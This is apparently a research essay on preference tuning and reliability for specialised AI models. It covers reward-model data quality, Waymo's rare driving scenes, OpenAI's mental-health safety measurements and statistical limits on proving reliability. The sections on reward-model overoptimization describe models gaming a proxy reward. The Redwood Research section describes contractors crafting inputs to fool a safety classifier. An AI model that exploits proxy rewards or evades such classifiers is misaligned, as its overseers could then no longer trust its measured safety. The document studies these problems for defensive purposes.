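The best evidence that data can outweigh size comes from reward models, which only judge answers. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public sources, and kept 26 million after checking. Human annotators verified a small part of the data. Language models labelled more, using similar human-checked pairs as examples and focusing on the kinds of pair the current reward model got wrong. Automatic consistency checks filtered the rest.

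The table compares their models with the best earlier open reward model. The average covers seven general benchmarks, and factuality is one part of RewardBench v2.

| Reward model | Parameters | Average | Factuality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier open model | 70 billion | 73.8 | 74.1 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 | 0.6 billion | 70.9 | 58.2 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 | 1.7 billion | 75.2 | 65.8 |
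| Skywork, built on Qwen3 | 4 billion | 77.8 | 77.3 |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 | 8 billion | 79.3 | 79.8 |
| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 85.8 | 84.6 |

The model with 1.7 billion parameters did better on average than one about 40 times its size, but it was much worse at recognising factual errors. A hospital that chose a judge by its average score could easily miss this weakness. Larger models still did better when the data stayed the same, and the starting model also mattered, since the two models with eight billion parameters differ by 6.5 points. The Skywork models also had newer starting models and a very large number of pairs, so the comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model doesn't isolate the effect of data quality.

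Tests within the project better isolate the effect of data quality. In an early version, adding 12 million unchecked pairs gave no improvement over the small initial dataset. Training on about 290,000 checked pairs, or 1.8% of that version's data, was enough for an eight-billion-parameter model to outperform the earlier 70-billion-parameter one.

The reward model's score also depended on how people checked the pairs. Its average rose by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 when they also had notes on what to look for, and by 3.2 when they could use search engines, code execution and other AI tools. In a separate test, labelling by language models without human examples added only 0.1 points. Developers of medical models might therefore gain more by giving their experts the records and time to check each answer than by hiring more experts to read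 answers quickly.

Other work finds that more data is not always better. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that about 10,000 examples, or a tenth of a dataset, can be enough for a reward model, and that the mix of examples may matter more than their number. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the amount of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% made overall results noticeably worse.

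Good data can also go out of date. Lambert advises collecting comparisons on outputs from the model in training or a close relative, because different models write in different ways and make different mistakes. Developers who buy human comparisons often have to throw out much of the early data because of quality problems.

### When more training makes the model worse

Training against a reward model can improve a model at first and then damage it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every stage of training would have cost too much, so the team used a reward model with six billion parameters instead and treated its score as the true reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between three million and three billion parameters, on 90,000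 of these pairs. They then optimised a language model against each proxy while tracking the true reward.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$, which leaves the language model unchanged, samples $n$ answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. In both cases, the proxy score kept rising while the true reward rose and then fell. These formulas fit the true reward well:

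$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(a - b\log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the starting model. The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the proxy and the method; $a$ describes the initial gain and $b$ how quickly it wears off. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0.2, the true reward under best-of-$n$ peaks at 1.25 when $d$ is 2.5 and returns to zero when $d$ is 5. Halving $b$ doubles both the height of the peak and the value of $d$ at which it occurs. The team fitted the best-of-$n$ formula on values of $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

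A larger proxy lowered $b$, so training could go further and raise the true reward more before it began to fall. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many new comparisons helped substantially, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A specialised developer with only a few hundred expert comparisons may therefore be unable to train a useful reward model, although the threshold will depend on the task.

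The penalty for moving away from the reference model did not raise the peak true reward. It worked like stopping training earlier, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Their labels matched the true reward by definition, so the curves don't include the harm from human raters' mistakes.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same pattern in DPO. The formula for reinforcement learning also described how often GPT-4 preferred the DPO-tuned model's answers. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

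Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how far a developer should train with a given amount of data. They treat tuning as a search for the best of many random answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve. In simplified form, the best achievable gain is about

$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min(K, \log M)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons, $K$ is the permitted divergence from the starting model, and $\sigma_R$ is the spread of the true rewards. Extra comparisons stop helping once $\log M$ exceeds $K$, and extra divergence stops helping once $K$ exceeds $\log M$. The two should therefore grow together. For 10,000 comparisons $\log M$ is 9.2, and for a million it is 13.8, so 100 times as much data justifies only 50% more divergence. Doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take a trillion.

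The team tested the prediction with a true reward model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The square root of $\log M$ fitted the peak reward closely, even when noise changed 33.6% of the labels. They have not yet tested the prediction with human preferences or by fine-tuning a model. The theory also assumes that developers choose pairs without knowing how good the answers are. Targeting a reward model's known mistakes, as Liu and colleagues did, might therefore achieve more with the same number of pairs.

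### What larger models gain from tuning

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, tuned models of different sizes against the same 32-billion-parameter reward model. The average gain on mathematics, coding and science tests fell from 4.4% for a model with nine billion parameters to 1.9% for one with 200 billion. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes of language model and also found that the larger one gained less from tuning, although it started higher and performed better overall.

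These results seem to conflict with *Rubric Curriculum RL*, in which tuning helped a 14-billion-parameter model much more than one with 0.6 billion. The results may differ because the studies tested different ranges of model size. A very small model may produce too few good answers for tuning to reinforce, while a very large one may already avoid most of the mistakes that a fixed reward model can recognise. This is a guess, because no single study covers the whole range.

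Hou and colleagues also compared reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger model led to better results on reasoning tests, where many answers are either right or wrong, but the smaller one did better on a test of general preferences, possibly because the larger one had learned the noise in the human labels. This may explain why larger reward models did better in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, where the labels had no noise, and in those by Liu and colleagues, where people and programs had checked the labels. A larger reward model is probably more worthwhile once the labels are clean.

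Adding training data also had limits. For reward models, a wider range of prompts helped more than extra answers to the same prompts. When Hou and colleagues trained the language model on more prompts, the reward kept rising but most test results soon levelled off.

### Why data and competence depend on each other

The value of better data depends on how often the model already gives the right answer. Suppose a small model gives the right answer 1% of the time and a larger one 50% of the time, and experts prefer the right answer in 95% of comparisons. The table shows how often each model would give the right answer after tuning, according to the formula for the optimum with $\beta = 1$.

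| Labels for this kind of case | Small model (1% before tuning) | Larger model (50% before tuning) |
|---|---|---|
| None flipped | 16% | 95% |
| 20% flipped | 3.3% | 77% |
| 80% flipped | 0.3% | 23% |

The small model improves a great deal when trained on clean labels but is still usually wrong. Although the larger model starts out competent, training it on mostly wrong labels leaves it much worse than it began.

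A lower $\beta$ would let the small model move further towards the right answer, but if it moves too far, errors in the reward model do more harm than good. To make an answer certain when it starts with probability $p_0$, training has to move the model by a divergence of $\log(1/p_0)$. That is 0.7 for an answer the model gives half the time, 4.6 for one it gives once in 100 attempts, and 11.5 for one it gives once in 100,000. The last figure is more than the 9.2 that 10,000 comparisons would justify. The comparison is rough, because developers limit the average divergence over all inputs and a single hard case can exceed it. But a capable model still needs to move less, so it is less likely to move too far. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward peaked at almost the same divergence for both sizes of language model, which suggests that the reward model largely determines how far training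 can safely go.

Competence can come from a larger model, a better starting model or earlier training on the task. Poutine, for example, is a driving model that needed only 479 labelled frames for its final tuning after extensive pre-training. If a developer's model already gives the right answer in a fair share of attempts, the next part of the budget should go on checking the labels. Otherwise, it should go on making the model more capable.

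## Rare and dangerous cases

Careful labelling improves a model only on the kinds of case that the labels cover. If a kind of case makes up 0.03% of a model's inputs, 10,000 comparisons chosen at random will contain three examples of it on average, with a 5% chance of containing none. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons before they did much better than chance. Collecting 2,000 examples of this kind of case at random would take almost seven million comparisons. The developer might also see little reason to try, since failing every such case would lower the model's average accuracy by only 0.03 percentage points.

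Developers therefore have to search for rare cases and spend their experts' time on them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, and OpenAI have both published detailed figures on how they did this.

### Finding unusual scenes in 6.4 million miles

Waymo's cars record far more driving than anyone could label, and nearly all of it is uneventful. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company found the exceptions. Waymo sorted scenes into 11 categories, such as construction zones, cyclists, debris and emergency vehicles, and wrote criteria for them. A scene would qualify if, for example, a cyclist lost control nearby or a pedestrian crossed in poor visibility. Programs checked the criteria against automatic records of where other road users were and where they were heading, and Google's Gemini model searched for unusual objects.

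In a trial on 6,391,012 miles of driving, the criteria selected 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of that, or roughly 0.03% of the total. The public dataset contains 4,021 scenes of 20 seconds each, with 2,037 for training, 479 for validation and 1,505 for testing. If Waymo had labelled scenes at random, it would have needed about 1.6 million to get 479 as unusual as those in the validation set.

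For each scene, raters identified when the danger first became visible on camera. An existing model generated up to 64 paths for the next five seconds, and a program narrowed them down, usually to fewer than 12. The raters chose three, including at least one good one, and scored each out of 10. A path lost two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time, and one point for needless braking or inefficiency. Raters could deduct more when a path had several faults. A path with a single safety fault can therefore score 8, the same as one that brakes needlessly and then hesitates.

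### The rater feedback score

A tested model's path will rarely match any of the three rated paths exactly, so the rater feedback score gives credit for coming close to one that the raters liked. Each rated path has a "trust region" around it, a rectangle that marks how far another path can differ and still count as the same manoeuvre. At 40 kilometres per hour or more, the region three seconds ahead extends 1 metre to each side and 4 metres forwards and backwards, increasing to 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five seconds. At walking pace, the region is about half as large.

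If $s$ is the raters' score for a path, the model's path earns

$$s \times 0.1^{\max(d-1,\;0)}$$

where $d$ is its distance from the rated path, divided by the limit in that direction. The calculation uses whichever direction gives the larger $d$. Inside the region, $d$ is at most 1 and the model earns the full score. If the limit is 1 metre and the model's path is 1.2 metres to the side of one rated 10, it earns 6.3, and at 1.4 metres it earns 4. The model gets the best result from any of the three paths, averaged over the two times. Any average below 4 is then raised to 4.

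A minimum score of 4 is reasonable for a path unlike any of the three rated paths, because it may be a sensible option that nobody rated. But a path that would hit a pedestrian also gets a 4. Averaging hides more of the danger, since a model with a mean of 8 could score 8 in every scene, or 10 in two thirds of scenes and 4 in the rest.

The score measures something that distance from the recorded path does not. The two measures were only loosely related among 19 entries to a competition Waymo held on this dataset.

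### What 479 labelled scenes added

The winning entry, *Poutine* (Rowe, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2025), shows how much a small number of well-chosen labels can improve a driving model. The team started from a general three-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. They first trained it to imitate recorded driving, using 83 hours of ordinary driving in Japan and 11 hours of Waymo's unusual scenes, and to write short explanations of each manoeuvre, using examples generated by a larger model. They then trained it with GRPO on the 479 scenes with public ratings, using the rater feedback score as the reward. This second stage took 12 hours on four graphics processors.

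| Training | Validation scenes | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| None on driving | 5.59 | – |
| Japanese driving only | 7.74 | – |
| Waymo scenes only | 7.95 | – |
| Both | 8.12 | 7.91 |
| Both, then GRPO on 479 ratings | – | 7.99 |

The imitation stage added 2.53 points, while the ratings stage added 0.08. The two figures come from different sets of scenes, but that difference can't explain so large a gap. Poutine would have won the competition without the ratings stage. Part of the gain from imitation probably came from learning to produce a usable path at all, since the untrained model scored not far above the minimum.

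Training on ordinary Japanese driving alone accounted for most of the improvement in unusual American scenes. GRPO also worked better on the model trained on this data than on one that was not. Both results support the view that preference tuning needs a competent starting model.

Xu, Lin and colleagues credit much of Poutine's success to its reward. They compare Poutine with AutoVLA, another entry trained with GRPO, which used distance from the recorded path as the reward and scored 7.56. But Poutine scored 7.91 before any reinforcement learning, so the reward can account for only a small part of the difference.

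Having an AI model do the comparing can also get more from each unusual scene. *VL-DPO* (Xu, Jerfel and colleagues, 2026) started from a Waymo model that predicts how traffic will move. The Waymo model generated 12 paths for each scene, and Gemini 2.5 Pro described the scene, listed the hazards and chose the best path. Pairing that choice with each of the others gave 11 preference pairs for DPO.

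| Training | Rater feedback score | Average distance from target path (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| None on these scenes | 7.29 | 3.20 |
| DPO on Gemini's choices only | 7.44 | 3.79 |
| Imitation of the top-rated path only | 7.84 | 3.08 |
| Imitation plus DPO on human ratings | 8.01 | 2.67 |
| Imitation plus DPO on Gemini's choices | 8.16 | 2.88 |

As in *TakeAD*, imitation and preference tuning worked best together. Gemini's pairs produced a higher score than the human ones, but Gemini supplied 11 comparisons per scene and the raters three, so the number of comparisons may matter more than who judged them. The paths Gemini chose scored 7.30, barely above the 7.23 for the model's most likely paths. These scores are not comparable with Poutine's, because the Waymo model had also trained on the company's private data and received maps and traffic-light states.

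### Tests in which nothing can crash

*How Much Should a VLA Trust Its Reasoning?* (Seo and Joa, 2026) now has the highest published score on the hidden test, 8.135, ahead of the next best at 8.079. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, turns images and text into actions. Seo and Joa left an existing driving model unchanged and trained a small controller that sets how strongly the model's written reasoning influences its path. On 358 other scenes, the controller raised the score only from 8.24 to 8.30, so the underlying model accounts for nearly all of the result.

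All of these scores are open-loop. The model proposes a path once, and a program compares it with paths that people have already rated. The car never moves and other road users never react, so no collision is avoided or caused, and a slight drift towards the kerb cannot grow into a crash. Waymo chose this kind of test because simulating realistic camera images would have cost too much.

Seo and Joa also tested their model in a driving simulator, and the results show that open-loop scores can mislead. Removing all the written reasoning improved the open-loop score, bringing the proposed paths 3.3% closer to the recorded ones. But when the model drove through 300 simulated scenes in closed loop, removing the reasoning raised the number of collisions that were its fault from 13 to 21. The controller did better on both tests, with seven collisions. Each version drove each scene only once.

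### Conversations about suicide and psychosis

Dangerous conversations are about as rare in ChatGPT as unusual scenes are on the road. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated how often these conversations occur and how much an update to GPT-5 had improved the answers. The table gives these estimates, where "bad answers" are those that fell short of the company's rules.

| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance on AI |
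|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users in a week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Fall in bad answers, live use | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Fall in bad answers, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Good answers in automated test, before and after | 27%, 92% | 77%, 91% | 50%, 97% |

Small shares of ChatGPT's users are still many people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If the shares have stayed the same, about 1.35 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 630,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania.

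Even finding these conversations is difficult. Suppose a detector catches 90% of the messages that suggest psychosis or mania and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the others. If a million messages include 100 real cases, it would catch 90 of them and wrongly flag about 1,000 other messages, so only about one in 12 flagged messages would be a real case. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease and warns that small changes in measurement can substantially change its estimates.

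The more than 170 clinicians who took part compared answers, wrote ideal replies, rated or analysed the models' replies, or advised on the general approach. OpenAI also wrote detailed guides to good and bad behaviour in these conversations, and used them to train and evaluate the model. Outside experts reviewed the guides. OpenAI does not say how much of the training used preferences.

The improvement was smaller in the clinicians' review of more than 1,800 answers than on the other measures. One reason may be that the clinicians compared the new model with the older GPT-4o, while the other figures are relative to the August version of GPT-5. Another may be that an automated test based on the same guides as the training partly measures how well the model learned them. Clinicians agreed with each other on 71–77% of verdicts, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if half the answers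 were bad.

The automated tests also don't show how often ChatGPT gives bad answers in ordinary use. OpenAI built them from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, which made a low starting score likely.

### Later versions and outside tests

The improvement did not carry over fully to the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports that the score on the mental health test fell from 0.944 for the October version to 0.883 for GPT-5.1 Instant. The failure rate roughly doubled, from 5.6% to 11.7%. Tests on live users suggested a slight improvement, but bad answers were so rare that the result had wide error bars.

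OpenAI later turned to dangers that build up slowly. Something the user wrote an hour earlier can reveal the danger in a seemingly harmless question about medicine doses. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes new training for such cases and short notes that carry safety information from one conversation to the next. In the company's tests of long conversations about suicide and self-harm, safe responses improved by 50%.

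Tests with simulated users can also reveal a decline that fixed tests miss. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) compares GPT-5.6 Sol with the model it replaced in August. On a fixed set of difficult self-harm conversations, the two scored almost the same, 0.934 and 0.937. When a simulated user adapted to the model's replies and kept pushing, the score dropped from 0.967 for the older model to 0.901 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the share of unsafe replies tripled. OpenAI saw no such increase in unsafe replies in live use. In September, OpenAI described its next model, GPT-6 Astra, as significantly safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in higher-risk scenarios.

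Outside researchers have confirmed the original problem. *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* tested three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025, about five weeks before the update. It used 79 statements suggesting psychosis and 79 similar statements without psychotic content. NEI's *This Month in Psychopharmacology* reports that the odds of a less appropriate rating were about nine times higher for the psychotic statements with GPT-5, and about 43 times higher with the free version. These results provide a baseline but don't measure the effect of the update.

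Evidence from after the update is mixed. 404 Media reported on a test in which a simulated user developed a delusion over 116 turns. GPT-4o was among the riskiest models, while the newer GPT-5.2 did better. But psychologists in Britain found that the free version of ChatGPT-5 still gave troubling and sometimes dangerous advice, according to eWeek's *Experts Sound Alarm as ChatGPT-5 Reinforces Delusions, Study Finds* (2025).

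*Beyond Simulations* (2026) reports harmful answers to 12% of self-harm prompts for GPT-5, 44% for GPT-5.1 and 29% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI found no such rise in its own self-harm tests, where GPT-5.1 Instant scored slightly higher than the October model. The paper's figure for Ash, a commercial mental health chatbot, is 0.4%, but a test that so strongly favours a competing product needs independent repetition.

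A model's answers can also depend on how people reach it. In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) put 30 questions to five models in March 2026. They asked each question 100 times through the public app and 100 times through the API, the interface that other companies use to build products. Clinicians had rated six of the questions as very dangerous to answer. ChatGPT answered these directly 35 times out of 600 in the app and once out of 600 through the API. Of the 35 direct answers, 25 were to the same question, so a user who asked it once would usually have seen a safe reply.

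Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a much larger difference in the opposite direction, giving no direct answers in the app and 289 out of 600 through the developers' interface. Cantor and colleagues conclude that much of the safety people see in an app can come from instructions and filters around the model. A developer who builds a crisis service on the bare model may not get that protection. The study counted only whether an answer was direct. This is a rough measure, because a flat refusal can also harm someone who needs help.

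### Looking for failures on purpose

Waymo and OpenAI mostly worked from cases that had already happened. Developers can also try to create dangerous cases before users encounter them. In adversarial training, people or programs search for inputs that make a model fail, and developers train the model on those inputs.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran an early test in 2022, described in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. A language model continued short stories, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation in which someone got hurt. On ordinary stories, the classifier with a strict threshold cut the share of continuations containing an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the lowest rate the team could measure.

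Contractors then wrote stories designed to fool the classifier, some using software that suggested which words to change, and the team retrained it on those stories. Contractors could still find new failures afterwards, but finding one took 26 minutes with the software, up from 13, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The team later wrote that it had fallen well short of its aim of building a system that never failed as far as anyone could tell, and that this adversarial training had not lowered the failure rate on randomly chosen stories.

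The project trained a classifier on labelled examples rather than preference pairs, but the same search could supply rejected outputs for DPO. The result also suggests a limit that would apply to DPO, since people who search for failures find the kinds they can think of, and training on those may do little to prevent those that turn up by chance.

OpenAI's simulated users automate part of this search, and the company says they have helped it improve safety. Latent adversarial training avoids the search for dangerous inputs by disturbing the model's internal activations in ways that cause bad behaviour, then training the model to behave well despite the disturbance. In 2024, Casper and other researchers reported that this usually made models more resistant to types of attack left out of training. The researchers still chose those attacks, so the result is only indirect evidence about situations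 nobody anticipated.

### Giving more weight to the worst outcomes

Ordinary preference tuning maximises an average, in which a rare disaster counts for very little. A risk-averse objective counts only the worst outcomes. The best-known version, conditional value at risk, comes from finance:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} q_u \, du$$

Here a share $u$ of outcomes score at or below $q_u$, so the formula gives the average score over the worst share $\alpha$ of outcomes. If $\alpha$ is 1%, only the worst 1% of outcomes affect training.

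Suppose one driving model scores 8 in ordinary scenes and 0 in the 0.03% that are dangerous, while a more cautious model scores 7.9 everywhere. The first has the better overall average, 7.998 against 7.9. But the worst 1% of its outcomes, made up of the dangerous scenes and a larger number of ordinary ones, averages 7.76. The cautious model's worst 1% still averages 7.9, so it ranks higher under the risk-averse objective.

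The advantage of caution depends on how people score a disaster. If the lowest possible score were 4, as it is for the rater feedback score, the first model's figure would rise from 7.76 to 7.88 and the advantage would almost disappear. Developers who want to train against the worst outcomes therefore need a scale that scores a crash far lower than a clumsy turn.

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) applied conditional value at risk to RLHF and reported fewer toxic outputs. Toxic text is much easier to collect and recognise than most medical errors. With $\alpha$ at 1%, only the worst 100 of 10,000 scenes affect training, so the developer needs many more scenes for training to be as reliable. Labelling mistakes also do more damage, because a good path accidentally rated 0 falls among the worst 1% and counts 100 times as much as it would in an ordinary average.

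Risk aversion also can't help with a kind of case that never appears in training. In a random sample of 10,000 scenes, the worst 1% would contain about three of the dangerous ones, or sometimes none. Developers would first have to find more such cases, then give them extra weight. Even a targeted search may yield too few, as the hand-picked cases in the infertility study suggest.

### Cases that nobody anticipated

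Waymo could search its records for a cyclist losing control because someone had listed that as a criterion. Its figure of 0.03% covers only scenes that matched a criterion and passed human review. The search would have missed a scene whose danger no criterion described, unless the scene matched a criterion for another reason.

OpenAI had no standard test for psychosis, mania or emotional reliance when it released the August version of GPT-5. It later ran new tests on that version, which scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, compared with 0.874 on an existing test about intent to self-harm (OpenAI, *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). The new scores were low partly because OpenAI had built the tests from known failures. Even so, the good self-harm score was a poor guide to how the model would handle delusions.

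Developers can estimate how often such surprises will occur, even without knowing what they will be. The Good-Turing formula, which grew out of wartime codebreaking, uses the kinds of event seen exactly once. If $n_1$ of $n$ recorded events are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next event belongs to a kind never seen before is about

$$\frac{n_1}{n}$$

If a company logs 10,000 incidents with its cars and 500 are unlike any other in the log, about 5% of future incidents will be of a new kind, provided that conditions stay the same. The estimate depends on how finely people divide incidents into kinds, and it does not measure how badly the model will handle the new ones.

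General competence offers some protection. Poutine scored 7.74 after training only on Japanese driving, which shows that a model can do fairly well in unusual scenes without training on any from the same dataset. But that score is an average over categories that Waymo had already thought of. Preference tuning can't begin to address a new kind of danger until someone has recorded an example, so the first people exposed to it depend on a driver, a clinician or a separate safety system being able to step in.

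## Whether the repair can be proved

A developer who tunes a model to remove a dangerous fault still has to show that the model now fails rarely enough. This can be harder than the repair, because the rarer the failures are, the more cases the developer has to test before one is likely to appear.

### How many cases a claim needs

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of cases, and each case is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ cases without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below $p$, a developer needs a clean run so long that a model failing at that rate would manage it only 5% of the time:

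$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation, which statisticians call the rule of three, works because $\log 0.05$ is about −3 and $\log(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. To claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, which IEC 61508 requires for its highest grade, the developer needs about 30,000 cases without a failure. One failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 cases, and two raise it to about 63,000.

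These figures assume that reviewers recognise every failure. The physicians who edited AI-drafted messages in the experiment by Biro and colleagues missed two thirds of the faulty drafts. If reviewers in a test missed the same share of failures, finding none in 30,000 cases would support a claimed failure rate of only about 1 in 3,300, and the developer would need 90,000 cases to claim 1 in 10,000.

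The cases also have to be independent, and repeated answers to the same question usually aren't. If a model answers $k$ questions $m$ times each, and $r$ is the correlation between answers to the same question, the test is worth about

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}$$

independent cases. Asking 1,000 questions 30 times each produces 30,000 answers, but with $r$ at 0.5 they are worth only about 1,900.

### Showing that tuning helped

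To show that tuning reduced failures, a developer has to compare two uncertain rates. If the failure rate falls from $p_1$ to $p_2$ and the developer tests each version on a separate set of cases, each set needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big(p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases. The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for a real difference to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. Detecting a fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 takes about 47,000 cases before tuning and another 47,000 after it. A fall from 5% to 2.5% takes only about 900 of each, so developers can prove the repair of a common fault fairly cheaply.

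Testers can save effort by running both versions on the same cases, since only cases where exactly one version fails help to tell the versions apart. If tuning repairs half of the failures and causes no new ones, about 16,000 cases are enough to detect the fall in the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. Any new failures raise the number of cases needed.

The tests described so far are much smaller. The table shows the strongest claim each test could support with 95% confidence if the model had made no errors.

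| Test | Cases | Failure rate below |
|---|---|---|
| Expert review of X-ray reports (Banerjee and colleagues) | 33 | 1 in 11 |
| Triage of patient messages (Savage and colleagues) | 200 | 1 in 67 |
| Simulated driving routes (*TakeAD*) | 220 | 1 in 73 |
| Infertility patients (*The Alignment Paradox*) | 821 | 1 in 274 |
| Waymo's test scenes | 1,505 | 1 in 502 |

None of the models came close to a perfect result. These tests were large enough to show that DPO had worsened the infertility model's diagnoses, but too small to distinguish a model that fails once in 1,000 cases from one that fails once in 10,000.

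### Software that nobody can test for long enough

Aviation engineers faced this problem decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that may fail only once in a billion ten-hour missions, or once every ten billion hours on average. Observing one failure would take an average of about 1.14 million years with one test unit and 114 years with 10,000.

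Repairing faults as they appear doesn't shorten the testing time enough. Butler and Finelli used data from an earlier experiment in which programmers had removed bugs from six programs one at a time. In one program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years of testing.

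The outlook is better for systems that handle few cases, because developers can test them faster than real cases arrive. If a test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with one input a day would need 1.3 years of testing to reach the same standard, instead of 1.14 million years. A radiology model is closer to this kind of system, since a hospital can quickly run thousands of archived X-rays through it. But someone also has to check each answer. If a radiologist needed ten minutes per report, checking 30,000 reports would take 5,000 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

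Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a clean record should lead an observer to believe. If the observer starts with no knowledge of the system and it then runs for a time $t_0$ without failing, the chance that it will run for a further time $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives only an even chance of another thousand. A much stronger claim needs strong evidence from elsewhere. In older kinds of engineering, a well-understood theory can supply that evidence, and builders can add a safety margin by making parts stronger than necessary. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software offers little of either, because it fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than when some measurable strain becomes too great. Preference tuning has the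 same difficulty, because the formula for its optimum predicts how probabilities will shift for a given reward but not which unfamiliar scans the model will misread.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its top grade but includes the caveat that extremely high reliability is very hard to demonstrate this way.

However, most specialised models don't need to be as reliable as flight controls. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where people are known to be quite prone to failure, so even a moderately dependable machine could reduce the risk. Showing that a model matches a person who errs once in 100 cases takes about 300 cases without an error, which a hospital can manage.

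### How far driverless cars have met the bar

Proof is harder for driving, because human drivers cause few deaths per mile. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers, who caused 1.09 deaths and 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. All figures in the table are for 95% confidence.

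| Claim to be shown | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with none during the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The cars' own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| Rate 20% lower than the human one, with 80% power | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock treated the human rate as exactly known, so these distances are underestimates. They concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release.

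Ten years later, Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost reaching the lowest of the three figures for deaths. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, its cars had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused serious injury or death. They had about three of these more serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. Waymo has driven far enough to pass all three of Kalra and Paddock's tests for injuries.

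Waymo's record is still too short to show whether its cars reduce deaths. Over the roughly 270 million miles they have driven, human drivers would cause about three deaths at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. Even with no deaths, Waymo would narrowly miss the easiest of the three tests, which requires 275 million miles. Its main safety figures also combine deaths with serious injuries. The company had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), so it added about 100 million in six months. At that pace, it would need more than 50 years to reach the 11 billion miles that the hardest test requires. A larger improvement would take fewer miles to detect. If the cars halve the death rate, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 1.1 billion miles, which Waymo could reach in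 a little over four years.

Other evidence favours Waymo's cars. An insurance industry institute compared crashes over roughly 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). A study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out that researchers can make such comparisons only for companies that publish their mileage.

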